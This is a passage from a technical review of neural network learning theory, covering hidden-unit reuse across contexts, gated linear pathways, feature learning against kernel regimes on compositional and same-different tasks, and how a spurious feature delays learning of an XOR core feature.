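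Flesch and colleagues also reanalysed recordings from two monkeys that judged either the colour or the motion of moving dots. One monkey's neurons showed the orthogonal geometry, while the other's mostly encoded a single feature. (Flesch and colleagues later corrected the figures, in which they had swapped the labels for colour and motion.)

### Turning a ReLU network into linear pathways

These experiments show what the hidden units do after training, but not why training produces that arrangement. One way to find out is to separate a ReLU's linear computation from its switching. A ReLU outputs max(0, w · x), which equals w · x multiplied by a switch that is 1 when w · x is positive and 0 otherwise. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) introduced gated deep linear networks, in which the experimenter sets the switches for each input and training changes only the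 weights. Each pathway through such a network is linear and learns only from the inputs for which it is switched on.

Linear pathways have learning curves that theorists can solve. Training breaks up into separate "modes", each linking a pattern of inputs to a pattern of outputs. With one hidden layer and small, balanced initial weights, the strength ω of a mode follows

τ dω/dt = 2ω(λ − δω),

where τ sets the time scale, λ measures how strongly the two patterns are correlated over the pathway's own training inputs, and δ is the variance of the input pattern. The strength grows almost exponentially at a rate proportional to λ, then levels off at λ/δ. (This form assumes that no other pathway is working on the same outputs.) From a tiny start, a pathway with a moderately larger λ can remove most of the error before its rivals have grown, which is why Saxe and colleagues describe learning as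 a race.

*Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) analyses ReLU networks using gated linear networks. For any ReLU network, a gated linear network whose units switch on and off in the same way produces the same outputs throughout training. This is true almost by definition, but it becomes useful when a few switching patterns cover all the hidden units, because the training dynamics then reduce to a few solvable curves.

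Their introductory example has four inputs. The first two coordinates form an exclusive-or (XOR) problem, which no linear rule can solve. The third is Δ for one label and −Δ for the other, so any Δ above zero allows a linear solution. Pathways that use this solution have λ = Δ/2, while pathways devoted to single inputs have λ = √(2 + Δ²)/4, and pathways with a larger λ learn faster. The two values are equal at Δ = √(2/3), or about 0.82. Simulated ReLU networks used whichever pathways were faster, so below 0.82 they learned a nonlinear boundary even though a linear one would have worked.

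### Why hidden units serve several contexts

In the main task, the network receives one of eight items and one of three contexts, and must list the item's properties. One block of properties is the same in every context, and three other blocks each apply in only one. The ReLU network had 700 hidden units and very small initial weights, and trained on all 24 inputs with squared error.

Jarvis and colleagues found that a gated network with four pathways reproduced the ReLU network's learning curve. One pathway was active for every input, and each of the other three was active in two of the three contexts. No hidden units were specific to one context. A two-context pathway produces outputs for properties that don't apply in the current context, and the other pathways learn to cancel them. A gated network with single-context pathways learned more slowly and did not match the ReLU network.

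The race between pathways explains why reuse is faster. Jarvis and colleagues prove that removing input features or output properties from a pathway's data can never increase its largest λ. They rely on simulation for the choice between one-context and two-context pathways.

A short calculation, which is not in the paper, suggests where the advantage comes from. It assumes that all four blocks have the same structure. A pathway active in g contexts is trained on the shared block g times and on g of the context-specific blocks once each, so its λ for a given distinction between items, such as plants against animals, is proportional to √(g² + g). That is 1.4 for one context, 2.4 for two and 3.5 for three. The always-active pathway therefore learns first, while the two-context pathways grow 1.7 times as fast as the single-context ones.

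That advantage disappears once the always-active pathway has learned what each item predicts on average. The remaining errors for an item then sum to zero over the three contexts, so the errors in any two contexts add up to the negative of the error in the third. A two-context pathway and a single-context pathway therefore have the same λ, so the preference for reuse probably arises early in training.

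Jarvis and colleagues also offer a proof that their four-pathway description is unique, but it covers only units that switch according to context alone and units that respond to a single input. A ReLU can also respond to a group of items in one context, as the units of the four-unit context network for CD-3 do. Better evidence is that clustering the hidden units by when they were active recovered the same four patterns.

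Reuse increased with the number of contexts. With three, four or five contexts, the networks had one always-active pathway plus one pathway per context, each active in all contexts but one. Adding a second hidden layer did not produce separate modules either. The first layer was active for every input, so it acted as a linear layer, while the second had an always-active pathway and pathways for two of the three contexts. Learning was less regular, and the drops in error came at varying times over 100 runs.

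### Do the two studies disagree?

Flesch and colleagues found many units that responded in only one context, and Jarvis and colleagues found none. The pattern Jarvis and colleagues did find may explain both results. One pathway was always active, and each of the others was active in all contexts but one. With only two contexts, each of those other pathways would be active in exactly one. The always-active pathway would correspond to the units that Flesch and colleagues found responding in both contexts. The match is loose, because those units could be deleted without loss, and Jarvis and colleagues did not apply their analysis to a two-context version of their task.

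Another possible explanation is the difference in inputs. *When and why modular representations emerge* (Johnston and Fusi, 2026) reports that separate groups of units emerge for context-dependent behaviour only when the input is low-dimensional. The spots in the earlier study vary along two dimensions, whereas every item in the later one has its own input unit. Varying the number of contexts and the input coding separately could distinguish between the explanations.

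Task similarity probably matters too. In *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, networks trained on five choice tasks used largely overlapping activity patterns for four of them, but nearly orthogonal patterns for the fifth, which required working memory.

Shared units can also carry separate computations. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, studied recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. In networks with the smooth tanh nonlinearity, deleting directions in the space of hidden activity could impair one of two unrelated tasks without harming the other, but deleting groups of units could not. Counting single-context units can therefore miss a separation that exists across the population.

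The geometry may also depend on when training stops. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) measures whether a network represents a concept, such as shape, along the same direction in different contexts, such as different colours. In the paper's solvable linear model, smaller initial weights raised the peak of this alignment during training, but the final alignment depended only on the data. In wide ReLU networks, the final alignment depended more on the inputs and less on the targets than in linear networks. The orthogonal geometry might therefore change with the input coding, even in the same regime.

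### Does sharing units make a context shortcut more likely?

Neither main study can answer this question directly, because both trained their networks on every stimulus in every context, and neither used held-out combinations to test for a context shortcut. In the spot task, context alone does not even predict the reward. Flesch and colleagues call it an open question how the two regimes compare in generalisation.

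Saxe and colleagues measured generalisation in a routing task. A network had to send a signal from one of several input channels to one of several output channels, and some routes never occurred in training. Networks with small initial weights learned a hidden representation that was the same for every input channel. They generalised to the untrained routes once training covered about 40% of all routes, while networks with large initial weights did not generalise. But the required mapping was identical on every route, and the experimenters set the gates by hand. In the context-dependence task, by contrast, a network could not answer correctly from a representation that discarded the context.

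Sharing by itself does not settle which rule a network computes. In the earlier notation, with c for the context and s₁ and s₂ for the features' categories, let d = ½(s₁ − s₂). The function

y = ½(s₁ + s₂) − 1.5c + max(0, d + c + ½) − max(0, d − c + ½)

has the correct sign on all 72 inputs of the context-dependence task. Both of its ReLUs respond in both contexts, and always-active units can supply the remaining terms. So a network can follow the context rule with shared units only.

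A network with only single-context units is as modular as possible, but it can still take the majority-vote shortcut. In context 1, one unit adds 1 to every output, and another subtracts 2 when both features indicate category 2. Units with the signs and categories reversed handle context 2.

Experiments also show that similar behaviour can come from different representations. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) found that hidden geometry differed greatly between the two regimes but robustness to noise in the task variables did not, because the networks computed nearly the same function of those variables. In *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus*, ReLU recurrent networks predicted sensory inputs accurately without developing the orthogonal codes that the researchers had recorded in mice.

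A network's representation matters more when a new classifier has to be trained on it. Yang and colleagues show that a linear classifier trained to recognise shape in red objects makes fewer errors on blue ones when the shape directions for the two colours are better aligned. But the network's own output weights were trained on both colours, so we can infer little from this result about the network's shortcuts.

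Sharing and the shortcut may still be linked on CD-3. The two voting units that fit its training data with the smallest weights each respond in both contexts, while the four units of the natural context network each respond in only one. If small weights determine which solution the network learns, sharing and the shortcut should appear together. The shared units would then be a sign of the shortcut, not its cause, so forcing units to specialise would not necessarily remove it.

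## Which compositional tasks does feature learning make solvable, and when does it hurt?

On CD-3, the solution with the smallest weights is a shortcut that uses hidden units that respond in both contexts. On some other tasks, reusing hidden units lets a feature-learning network generalise where a kernel-like one cannot. The clearest example is transitive equivalence (inferring A = C from A = B and B = C), where kernel-like networks fail because their output for a new pair is just a sum of one value per item.

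### One hidden unit for many pairs

Lippl and Stachenfeld trained one-hidden-layer ReLU networks on transitive equivalence. The feature-learning networks, which started from small weights, generalised correctly to new pairs, but the kernel-like networks, which started from large weights, failed. None of the 1,800 DSprites models with fixed image representations generalised systematically on this task either.

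Lippl and Stachenfeld attribute the success to the bias towards small weights, which favours using the same unit for overlapping pairs. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, shows how much smaller the weights can be when pairs share a unit. Suppose A, B and C form one class, D, E and F form another, and each pair is coded as 12 zeros and ones, six for each position.

A unit that responds with 1 to the pair (A, B) and to no other pair needs a weight of ½ for A in the first position, ½ for B in the second, and −½ for everything else. Its input weight vector has length √3. A unit with weights of ½ for A, B and C in both positions and −½ for D, E and F responds with 1 to all nine pairs from the first class and to no other pair. Its input weight vector also has length √3, so this one unit can replace nine single-pair units while having a weight vector only as long as each of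 theirs.

The shared unit also works for pairs left out of training. If (A, C) is missing, the unit still has a weight of ½ for A in the first position, which it uses for (A, B), and ½ for C in the second position, which it uses for (B, C). Its total input on (A, C) is 1, the same as on the training pairs. The full solution needs three more units of the same kind, one for pairs from the other class and two for mixed pairs, and has a total weight penalty of 6.93.

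This calculation compares particular designs and doesn't prove that training finds the most efficient one. But Lippl and Stachenfeld inspected the trained networks and found that each hidden unit had identical weights for equivalent items, as the explanation predicts.

The same mechanism might let feature-learning networks solve a variant of the context-dependence task in which two different cues signal each context. Kernel models fail on this variant. A feature-learning network could give both cues the same weights, so that what it learned with one cue would carry over to the other. Lippl and Stachenfeld describe the variant but report no experiment on it.

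In an image version of the transitive equivalence task, ConvNets trained on 20,000 pairs of MNIST digits for 150 epochs did not generalise to new pairs at all when the two digits lay exactly on top of each other. Generalisation improved as the digits were placed further apart. The networks probably failed on overlapping digits because they had no separate response to each digit from which to build a shared unit. Besides feature learning, the network therefore needed an input whose components it could separate.

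### Judging whether two new items are the same

Transitive equivalence tests new pairs of familiar items. In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, William Tong and Cengiz Pehlevan use a harder test, whose items never appear in training. Each item, or symbol, is a random vector of d numbers. The network receives two symbols side by side and must output whether they are identical. It trains on pairs made from L fixed symbols, where half of the pairs contain two identical symbols, and is tested on newly drawn ones.

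The network has one hidden layer of 1,024 to 4,096 ReLUs, has no bias terms, and is trained with the logistic loss. Its output is divided by a richness parameter γ, and the learning rate scales with γ² to compensate. At γ = 1 the network follows the maximal-update parameterisation and learns features. As γ approaches zero it becomes kernel-like, and the experiments used γ = 0.00001 to approximate that limit.

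Four hidden units are enough to express a solution. Write S(z) for the sum of the entries of a symbol z. The network computes

f(z, z′) = |S(z) + S(z′)| − ρ |S(z) − S(z′)|,

where each absolute value takes two ReLUs, because |t| = max(0, t) + max(0, −t). The units with positive output weights have "parallel" input weights, meaning that the half of the weight vector that reads z equals the half that reads z′. The units with negative output weights have "antiparallel" halves, which are exact opposites.

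If the two symbols are identical, the subtracted term is zero and the output is positive. If they differ, the two absolute values are random with the same distribution, and the output is negative with probability (2/π) arctan ρ. This probability is 50% for ρ = 1, 63% for ρ = 1.5 and 94% for ρ = 10. So a network with only four units needs much larger negative output weights than positive ones to reliably give a negative output when the symbols differ.

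Gradient descent can produce this arrangement because it adds an input to a unit's weights when a larger response would reduce the error, and subtracts it when a smaller response would. For a unit with a positive output weight, every identical pair adds the same vector to both halves of the weights, which makes the halves parallel. For a unit with a negative output weight, identical pairs subtract the same vector from both halves as long as the unit responds to them, while different pairs add a different vector to each half. The halves end up opposite, and the unit stops responding to identical pairs.

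Tong and Pehlevan approximated this process by treating each hidden unit as an independent random walk, and estimated that ρ settles at about 1.5. A wide network can manage with such a modest ratio because its units point in many directions, and the chance fluctuations partly cancel. For three or more training symbols, they estimate the accuracy on new symbols as

accuracy ≈ ½ + ½ Φ(√[2(L² − L) / (13(π − 2))]),

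where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The leading ½ comes from the identical pairs, which the network always gets right. For different pairs, the negative units outweigh the positive ones by an average amount that grows as L² − L, while the random variation grows only as the square root of that. The number 13 is (ρ² + 1)/(ρ − 1)² for ρ = 1.5.

The formula gives an accuracy of 0.91 for three training symbols, 0.95 for four and 0.97 for five, whatever the input dimension. Its derivation is heuristic, but its predictions closely matched simulations of the richest network. A theorem in the paper also shows that the parallel and antiparallel weights are a maximum-margin solution, though only for fixed output weights, an unlimited number of symbols, and squared activations instead of ReLUs. The reported accuracies are the best each network reached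 during training, so they don't show whether performance declined later.

### Why a kernel needs more symbols

A kernel-like network can also learn to judge whether two symbols are the same, because the symbols are random vectors that overlap slightly by chance. The inner product of a test pair (z, z) with a training pair of identical symbols (s, s) is 2 z · s. With a training pair of different symbols (s, s′), it is z · s + z · s′, and its square is on average half as large as in the identical case. The NTK is a convex function of the inner product, so it rates the test pair as slightly more similar, on average, to the identical training pairs than to the different ones.

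This signal is weak when the symbols' dimension d is large. With P training pairs, the signal grows as P/d and the random variation as √P, so P must grow as d² for the signal to stand out. Tong and Pehlevan's proof builds on this and keeps only pairs that share no symbols, so the number of symbols L must also grow as d². The resulting upper bound on the test error shrinks exponentially in L/d².

The bound implies that a number of symbols proportional to d² is sufficient for a kernel-like network, but not that it is necessary. The simulations suggest that this scaling is about right. Kernel-like networks often needed hundreds or thousands of symbols, and their accuracy for a given number of symbols fell as the dimension rose.

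Tong and Pehlevan also added noise to the symbols, so that two copies of the same symbol no longer matched exactly. With enough training symbols, the rich networks approached the best accuracy possible for an observer who knows how the symbols and noise are generated. Less rich networks levelled off at lower accuracies, but at high noise they still did better than an ideal observer who assumed every symbol came from the training set, so they had learned something about sameness that was not specific to the training symbols.

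### Same-different judgements on images

Tong and Pehlevan found the same result in two tests with simple images, using the same one-hidden-layer network and flattening each image into a list of pixels. One test used PSVRT images, which contain two blocks of black and white pixels at random locations, and the network had to report whether the blocks had the same pattern. Richer networks needed fewer training patterns to generalise to unseen ones. With a larger blank background, the rich networks still performed perfectly, while lazier ones became less accurate.

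Each Pentomino image contains two shapes made of five squares, which count as the same if one is a rotation of the other. The researchers held out some of the 18 possible shapes for testing. Richer networks again needed fewer training shapes, though their accuracy fell somewhat on larger images. Earlier researchers had used this task to argue for a training curriculum, because their network stayed at chance without one. Tong and Pehlevan's rich networks succeeded without a curriculum.

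In both tasks, the rich networks' weights contained recognisable but imperfect versions of the parallel and antiparallel pattern, while the lazy networks' weights had no visible structure. In the PSVRT example with a negative output weight, some pairs of image regions had opposite weights but others had equal ones, which Tong and Pehlevan could not explain.

### Which functions favour a trained network?

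A theory that covers more than same-different judgement would predict the advantage of feature learning from the target function. Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026) propose comparing two measures of the target's complexity in *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*. They mainly study functions on the unit circle, where every input is an angle and every function is a sum of waves.

Fourier complexity measures how hard the target is for the NTK. A wave with frequency k contributes to the squared kernel norm in proportion to k², so a rapidly oscillating function has a large norm. Making the network behind the kernel deeper changes only the constant of proportionality. Architectural complexity measures how large the weights must be to build the function with a deep ReLU network. It is a sum over layers, where each layer's term is close to the size of the weights needed in a one-hidden-layer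 network.

The two measures can differ greatly. A tent-shaped function, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, can be built from two ReLUs and has a complexity of 6. Composing L copies of it gives a sawtooth with 2^(L−1) peaks and an architectural complexity of at most 6L. Each extra layer therefore doubles the number of peaks but raises this bound by only 6.

Ganguli and Constantinescu derive that the NTK needs at least on the order of 4^L samples to learn the sawtooth, whereas the best possible method for networks of this size needs at most about L⁴. Ignoring constants, that is 17 million samples against 21,000 for L = 12, but the two numbers are equal for L = 4. Their proof takes a worst-case bound over all functions with the same kernel norm and applies it to the sawtooth, so the exact rate of 4^L is not firmly established. Exponential growth is still plausible, because a smooth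 kernel needs at least a few examples per oscillation.

A function that is easy to construct can still be hard to learn. Ganguli and Constantinescu trained networks with several architectures and optimisers, but none learned the sawtooth when L was about 5 or more. The error always stayed at about 1/12, the same as for a constant guess.

They therefore demonstrated the advantage on sparse parity, which networks can learn. Each input is a list of d values of +1 or −1, and the target is the product of k of them. With d = 30, k = 4 and 10,000 examples, the NTK's test error was 1.01, about the same as always guessing zero. The error of a two-layer ReLU network with 512 hidden units was 0.0000003, more than six orders of magnitude lower. The headline figure of four to six orders of magnitude does not hold in every setting. With d = 50, k = 4 and 5,000 examples, the network's error was only 16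 times lower than the NTK's.

Parity is related to transitive equivalence, where the correct answer is the product of two categories, each coded as +1 or −1. However, the parity experiment draws its test inputs from the same distribution as its training inputs, so a low error shows that a network needs fewer examples, not that it can handle combinations that training systematically left out. Much of the difficulty also comes from the irrelevant inputs, which make up 26 of the 30 in the main setting. A feature-learning network can align its hidden units with the relevant inputs, while the NTK treats all inputs alike. But every component in the context-dependence task matters in at least one context, so the parity result gives little reason to expect a similar gap between feature learning and the NTK there.

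### When the training facts leave the answer open

Sometimes a network fails to generalise because the training data don't determine the answer. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026) separates this problem from slow learning, using linear networks and artificial worlds of entities and relations. Each entity has a learned position and each relation a learned displacement. If relation x leads from entity a to entity b, then a's position plus x's displacement should equal b's position.

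Suppose that following relation x and then relation y always leads to the same place as following a third relation, z. The displacement of z should then equal the sum of the displacements of x and y. The training facts guarantee this equality if they include a path from a to b by x and from b to c by y, and also the fact that z leads from a to c. But if the z-facts only connect entities that lie on no such path, z's displacement can take many values without causing any training errors. Rydel gives an exact test for whether the facts determine a rule, and the test applies to networks of any depth.

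When the training facts did not determine z, networks got only 3% to 11% of the held-out z-facts right, even with further training. Rydel then added one fact that connected the two ends of a known path. After another 2,000 epochs (passes through the training facts), accuracy was 77% for networks with one layer of weights and 100% for those with two or three.

A single fact can also connect two larger structures. Rydel trained networks on two separate groups of entities that shared the same relations, so the facts fixed the layout of each group but not their positions relative to each other. On average, the networks correctly answered at most one of 80 questions across the groups. Adding one linking fact raised the average to between 78 and 80, depending on depth. In 468 of the 600 linked runs, the network lost at least one original fact as it adjusted to the link, but it recovered in all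 but one of those runs.

If the facts do determine a rule, how long it takes to learn depends on how strongly they constrain it. Rydel splits the training data into independent combinations of positions and displacements, each with a strength that sets how fast a one-layer network learns it. With 16 rules supported by different numbers of facts, typical learning times ranged from 4,000 to 21,000 epochs in one-layer networks, but only from 1,125 to 1,400 in three-layer networks. The theory predicted these times almost exactly from the initial weights.

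A one-layer network in Rydel's model is linear in its weights, so its training is exactly kernel-like. Deeper networks can change their representation, which made them faster but did not let them recover the undetermined rules. CD-3 poses a similar problem, and one pair from the held-out block would rule out the majority vote much as a linking fact rules out the wrong displacements. But a ReLU network could memorise that pair as an exception, which Rydel's model cannot do with a linking fact because it uses the same displacement for every fact about a relation.

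### When feature learning makes performance worse

Tong and Pehlevan's last image test shows that more feature learning is not always better. The network received two photographs from CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, and had to output whether they belonged to the same class. The test classes did not appear in training. To help with recognition, the researchers first passed the photographs through VGG-19, a convolutional network trained on other images, and kept its weights fixed.

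Richer networks generally did better with fewer training classes, but the richest, with γ = 1, did worst. Tong and Pehlevan suggest that it overfitted individual images. Because they recorded each network's best test accuracy during training, stopping the richest one earlier would not have improved its result. At γ = 0.1, the weights still tended to be parallel or antiparallel, so a moderate amount of feature learning was enough to produce the useful structure.

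For fully connected networks trained directly on image pixels, feature learning can be worse than no feature learning. Petrini, Cagnetta and colleagues compared the regimes on three standard image datasets, including CIFAR-10, in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (2023). They computed the kernel-like result from the exact NTK and approximated very wide feature-learning networks by averaging networks of 1,000 units. The kernel-like classifiers made fewer errors on test images.

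In their explanation, the preference for few, shared units is a disadvantage here. After feature learning, a network trained on n examples behaves as if it had at most about n distinct hidden units, however wide it is. Each ReLU puts a crease in the output where it switches on, so a function made from few units has visible creases between the training points. The NTK spreads the function over units pointing in every direction, which smooths out the creases. Even a constant function on a circle is hard to represent with a few ReLUs without bias terms, because an exact constant requires a continuous ring of units.

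Petrini and colleagues calculated the size of this effect for random target functions on a sphere. The test error falls as a power of the number of examples. For a very smooth target in five dimensions, the power is 2.5 for the NTK and 1.75 for feature learning, so ten times as many examples would cut the error about 316-fold with the NTK and 56-fold with feature learning. If the target is rough enough, the powers are the same. The derivation is not fully rigorous, but its predictions matched numerical experiments, including some in which very small initial weights produced the sparse units without any weight penalty.

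Images are not random functions on a sphere, so the researchers looked for a kind of smoothness that matters for recognition. A slightly warped photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so a good classifier's output should barely change. They measured how much the output changed when they warped an image by about one pixel, relative to its change under random noise of the same size. On all three datasets, the kernel-like classifiers were less sensitive to warping. This supports the explanation but is only a correlation, because the experiment did not vary smoothness alone and check whether accuracy changed with it.

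Feature learning also had a benefit on these images, because the networks learned to ignore uninformative pixels near the edges, but the loss of smoothness evidently outweighed it. Which effect is larger depends on the target. When the answer depends on only a few of the inputs, as in sparse parity, the advantage can shift completely to feature learning.

In later experiments on smooth targets, Ganguli and Constantinescu also found no general advantage for trained networks. Their targets were cosine waves with one to five half-periods over the input range. With 50 examples of the slowest wave, the trained network's error was about a tenth of the NTK's. With 5,000 examples, the NTK reached errors of about 10⁻¹¹, compared with 10⁻⁷ for the network. The NTK's advantage with more data is in the same direction as the effect Petrini and colleagues reported, but it doesn't test their explanation,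 because the network's error was close to the limit imposed by its width of 2,048 units and because, for inputs on a circle, they predict the same rate of improvement in both regimes.

The disadvantage on images also seems to be specific to fully connected networks. Modern convolutional networks benefit from feature learning on the same kind of data, and they become less sensitive to small deformations as they train. Petrini and colleagues point out that many of the best architectures are not stable to deformations before training, even though their filters respond to local patches, so they must become stable by learning features. Their theory doesn't explain why sparse features make convolutional networks smoother and fully connected ones less smooth.

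## How does a simple spurious feature crowd out the core feature during feature learning?

The weight-based explanation of the failure on CD-3 compares finished solutions and leaves out the order in which a network learns features. Order matters because a feature learned early reduces the error, and the error drives all further learning. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) traces this process from the first training step in a small ReLU network. The network has to learn a core feature, which determines the label, from data that also contain a spurious feature, which is only correlated with the label.

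### An XOR label with a linear shortcut

Each input is a list of d values of +1 or −1. The label is y = −x₁x₂, so it is +1 when the first two values differ and −1 when they match. This XOR function is the core feature. The third value, x₃, is the spurious feature, and it equals the label on all but a fraction λ of the examples. The other d − 3 values are random noise.

Examples where x₃ equals the label form the majority group, and the rest form the minority group. With λ = 0.1, a network that outputs x₃ is right on 90% of examples but wrong on every example in the minority group.

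The shortcut needs only a weight on x₃. XOR is harder because neither x₁ nor x₂ predicts the label by itself, so the network has to build hidden units that combine them.

The network has one hidden layer of ReLUs and trains both layers with the logistic loss. Each hidden unit starts with a random input weight vector of small length θ and an output weight of θ or −θ. Every step uses a fresh batch of examples (online stochastic gradient descent, or SGD), so the network cannot succeed by memorising. *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2024) proved that, without a spurious feature, a network of this kind can learn XOR from a number of examples proportional to d, up to powers of log d. A failure in LaBonte and Muthukumar's setting therefore comes from the shortcut rather than from an inability to learn XOR.

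### The spurious weight gets a head start

At first the network's outputs are close to zero, so every example affects the weights about equally. For a hidden unit with output weight a and weight w₃ on the spurious feature, ignoring small corrections, w₃ changes at the rate (½ − λ)a and a changes at the rate (½ − λ)w₃, where time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

These rates produce two phases. In the first phase, w₃ may start with the opposite sign to a, but a pushes it towards the same sign. The push is strong relative to w₃ because a has size θ, while w₃ is one of d entries in a vector of length θ, so it typically has size θ/√d. The signs soon agree in every unit. In the second phase, a and w₃ increase each other's magnitude, and both grow exponentially.

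The core weights can also grow exponentially, but they grow much more slowly at first. For a unit with positive a, the useful direction is x₁ − x₂. Inputs with x₁ − x₂ = 2 and inputs with x₁ − x₂ = −2 have the same label, so their effects on the unit cancel if it is active on both. They fail to cancel only when the noise puts the unit close enough to its threshold for the sign of x₁ − x₂ to determine whether it is active. At the start of training, this happens for a fraction of inputs proportional to 1/√d.

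LaBonte and Muthukumar's formulas allow a rough comparison for d = 100 and θ = 0.01, the values in their main simulations. If λ = 0.1, the spurious weight starts at about 0.001 and changes at a rate of 0.004 per time unit, while a core weight of the same size grows at 0.0004. The spurious feature therefore has a tenfold advantage at d = 100, and this advantage grows with the square root of the dimension.

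By the end of the exponential phase, the network's answer is x₃ on nearly every input. This part of the proof approximates the loss as linear in the network's output, which is accurate while the outputs are small. The network stays nonlinear in its weights, so the proof does not use a kernel approximation here.

### Large margins weaken the core feature's gradient

As the spurious weights grow, an example's margin comes to depend almost entirely on its group. Majority examples have a margin of about +γ and minority examples a margin of about −γ, where γ is the average of w₃² over units.

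The logistic loss scales an example's gradient by 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m is the example's margin. This factor is 0.5 at m = 0 but only 0.047 at m = 3. The majority examples, which make up nearly all the data, would still help the network learn XOR, but they now have little effect on the weights. The minority examples each have a strong effect but are too rare to make up for this.

The large spurious weight also makes it harder for a unit to switch to the core feature. That weight largely determines when the unit is active, so x₁ and x₂ rarely affect whether it crosses its threshold.

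LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, if λ shrinks faster than 1/log d as d grows, accuracy at the end of this phase tends to 1 on the majority group and to 0 on the minority group. The theorem also requires small initial weights and large batches.

The condition on λ keeps the spurious weight growing throughout the phase. Its growth rate is proportional to

(1 − λ)/(1 + e^γ) − λ/(1 + e^(−γ)),

where the first term comes from the majority group and the second from the minority group. The phase ends when γ reaches about log log d, which makes the first term about 1/log d. The second term is about λ, so λ has to be smaller than 1/log d. No other step of the proof needs this condition.

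The theorem covers a training time comparable to what the network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut, so it doesn't rule out the network learning XOR with longer training. Its setting is also fairly narrow, with a single hidden layer, inputs of +1 and −1, and one spurious feature.

The theorem is also limited to large batches, which remove most of the randomness from SGD. *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning* (2026) reports that networks relied less on shortcuts when trained with smaller batches and larger learning rates. Its proof covers only linear models, but experiments with deep networks showed the same effect. Ordinary training might therefore favour the shortcut less strongly than the theorem suggests.

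### With a fixed share of counterexamples, XOR can recover

If λ stays constant as d grows, the minority examples eventually limit the spurious weight. The weight stops growing once the two terms above are equal, at γ = log((1 − λ)/λ). Beyond that point, the minority examples push it back down.

LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated this case with d = 100, ten hidden units, a learning rate of 0.05 and batches of 5,000 examples. When λ was large enough, the spurious weights grew and then shrank, and several units began to learn XOR around step 500. In similar runs with 50 hidden units, networks trained with larger λ eventually classified both groups perfectly. With small λ, the minority margins stayed strongly negative.

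Different units learned XOR and the shortcut. Units with large core weights had small spurious weights, and vice versa. More units learned XOR when λ was larger, but some units kept encoding the spurious feature even after it was no longer needed.

### How long XOR takes to overtake the shortcut

The full dynamics for constant λ remain unsolved, so LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed a simplified model of a single hidden unit with a spurious weight and a core weight. The unit's output weight always has the same magnitude as its spurious weight. The spurious weight starts at its equilibrium, √log((1 − λ)/λ), and the core weight starts near zero.

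At this equilibrium, a majority example affects the weights with strength λ and a minority example with strength 1 − λ. Majority examples make up a fraction 1 − λ of the data, so each group has a total effect of λ(1 − λ). The two effects cancel for the spurious weight, because the groups disagree about it. They add up for the core weight, because XOR is right in both groups. Multiplying their sum by the squared output weight gives the core weight's exponential growth rate:

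R = 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ).

The time until the core weight equals the spurious weight is then log(spurious weight / initial core weight) / R. For an initial core weight of 0.001, which is typical of a random start with d = 100 and θ = 0.01, the formula gives the following times:

| λ | Spurious weight | Growth rate R | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.48 | 0.40 | 18 |
| 0.01 | 2.14 | 0.091 | 84 |
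| 0.001 | 2.63 | 0.014 | 571 |

At a learning rate of 0.05, a crossing time of 18 corresponds to about 370 steps. The spurious weight adds roughly 12 time units to reach its equilibrium for λ = 0.1 if it starts from 0.01. These times are of the same order as the 500 steps in the simulations.

The formula is best read as a guide to how the delay changes when λ is small. It assumes that one unit learns both features, whereas different units learned them in the simulations. It also treats an upper bound on the core weight's growth as an equality, so the actual crossing could come later. As λ approaches ½, R falls to zero, which would mean that the network never learns XOR when x₃ is uninformative, contradicting Glasgow's theorem. The formula fails there because it assumes that the output weight equals the spurious weight, which vanishes in that limit. In a real network, the output weight could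 grow together with the core weight.

### Earlier experiments with harder features

Many of these effects had already appeared in experiments. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained networks with 100 hidden units on inputs whose coordinates were +1 or −1, with the core and spurious features depending on separate sets of coordinates. In one task, the core feature was the product of ten coordinates and the spurious feature was the product of four. In another, both were "staircase" functions, such as the sign of x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where learning the short products makes the longer ones easier to learn.

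Simpler spurious features delayed learning of the core feature more, but even a spurious feature almost as complex as the core one caused some delay. The strength of the correlation had little effect until the spurious feature matched the label about 80% of the time, after which the delay rose steeply. Networks still eventually learned the core feature perfectly when the spurious feature matched the label 99% of the time, which supports reading LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem as a result about a long delay.

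Qiu and colleagues explained the delay with a calculation similar to the one behind R. Suppose one part of the network has learned the best prediction from the spurious feature alone, and the rest still outputs almost nothing. The correlation then multiplies the gradient for the core feature by 4λ(1 − λ), where λ is again the fraction of examples on which the spurious feature is wrong. This factor is 0.64 at λ = 0.2, 0.36 at λ = 0.1 and 0.04 at λ = 0.01, which fits the steep rise in the delay.

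### Separate units for the two features

Individual hidden units in these networks specialised in either the core or the spurious coordinates. Qiu and colleagues offer a partial explanation. If a unit's spurious weights are large enough, they alone determine when it is active. In an idealised network, the gradient on the unit's core weights is then exactly zero, so only units whose activity is not yet determined by the spurious weights alone can learn the core feature. A small network might have too few such units.

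The evidence for separate units in image networks is weaker. Qiu and colleagues refitted the last layer of a ResNet-50 to predict either the core or the spurious feature, and counted the units with large weights in each case. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds against land or water backgrounds, they found 135 units for the type of bird and 72 for the background, with six in common. A standard ResNet-50 has 2,048 units in the layer that feeds the classifier, so two random sets of these sizes would share about five. The small overlap shows that the two predictions mostly use different units, but it doesn't show that training causes this separation.

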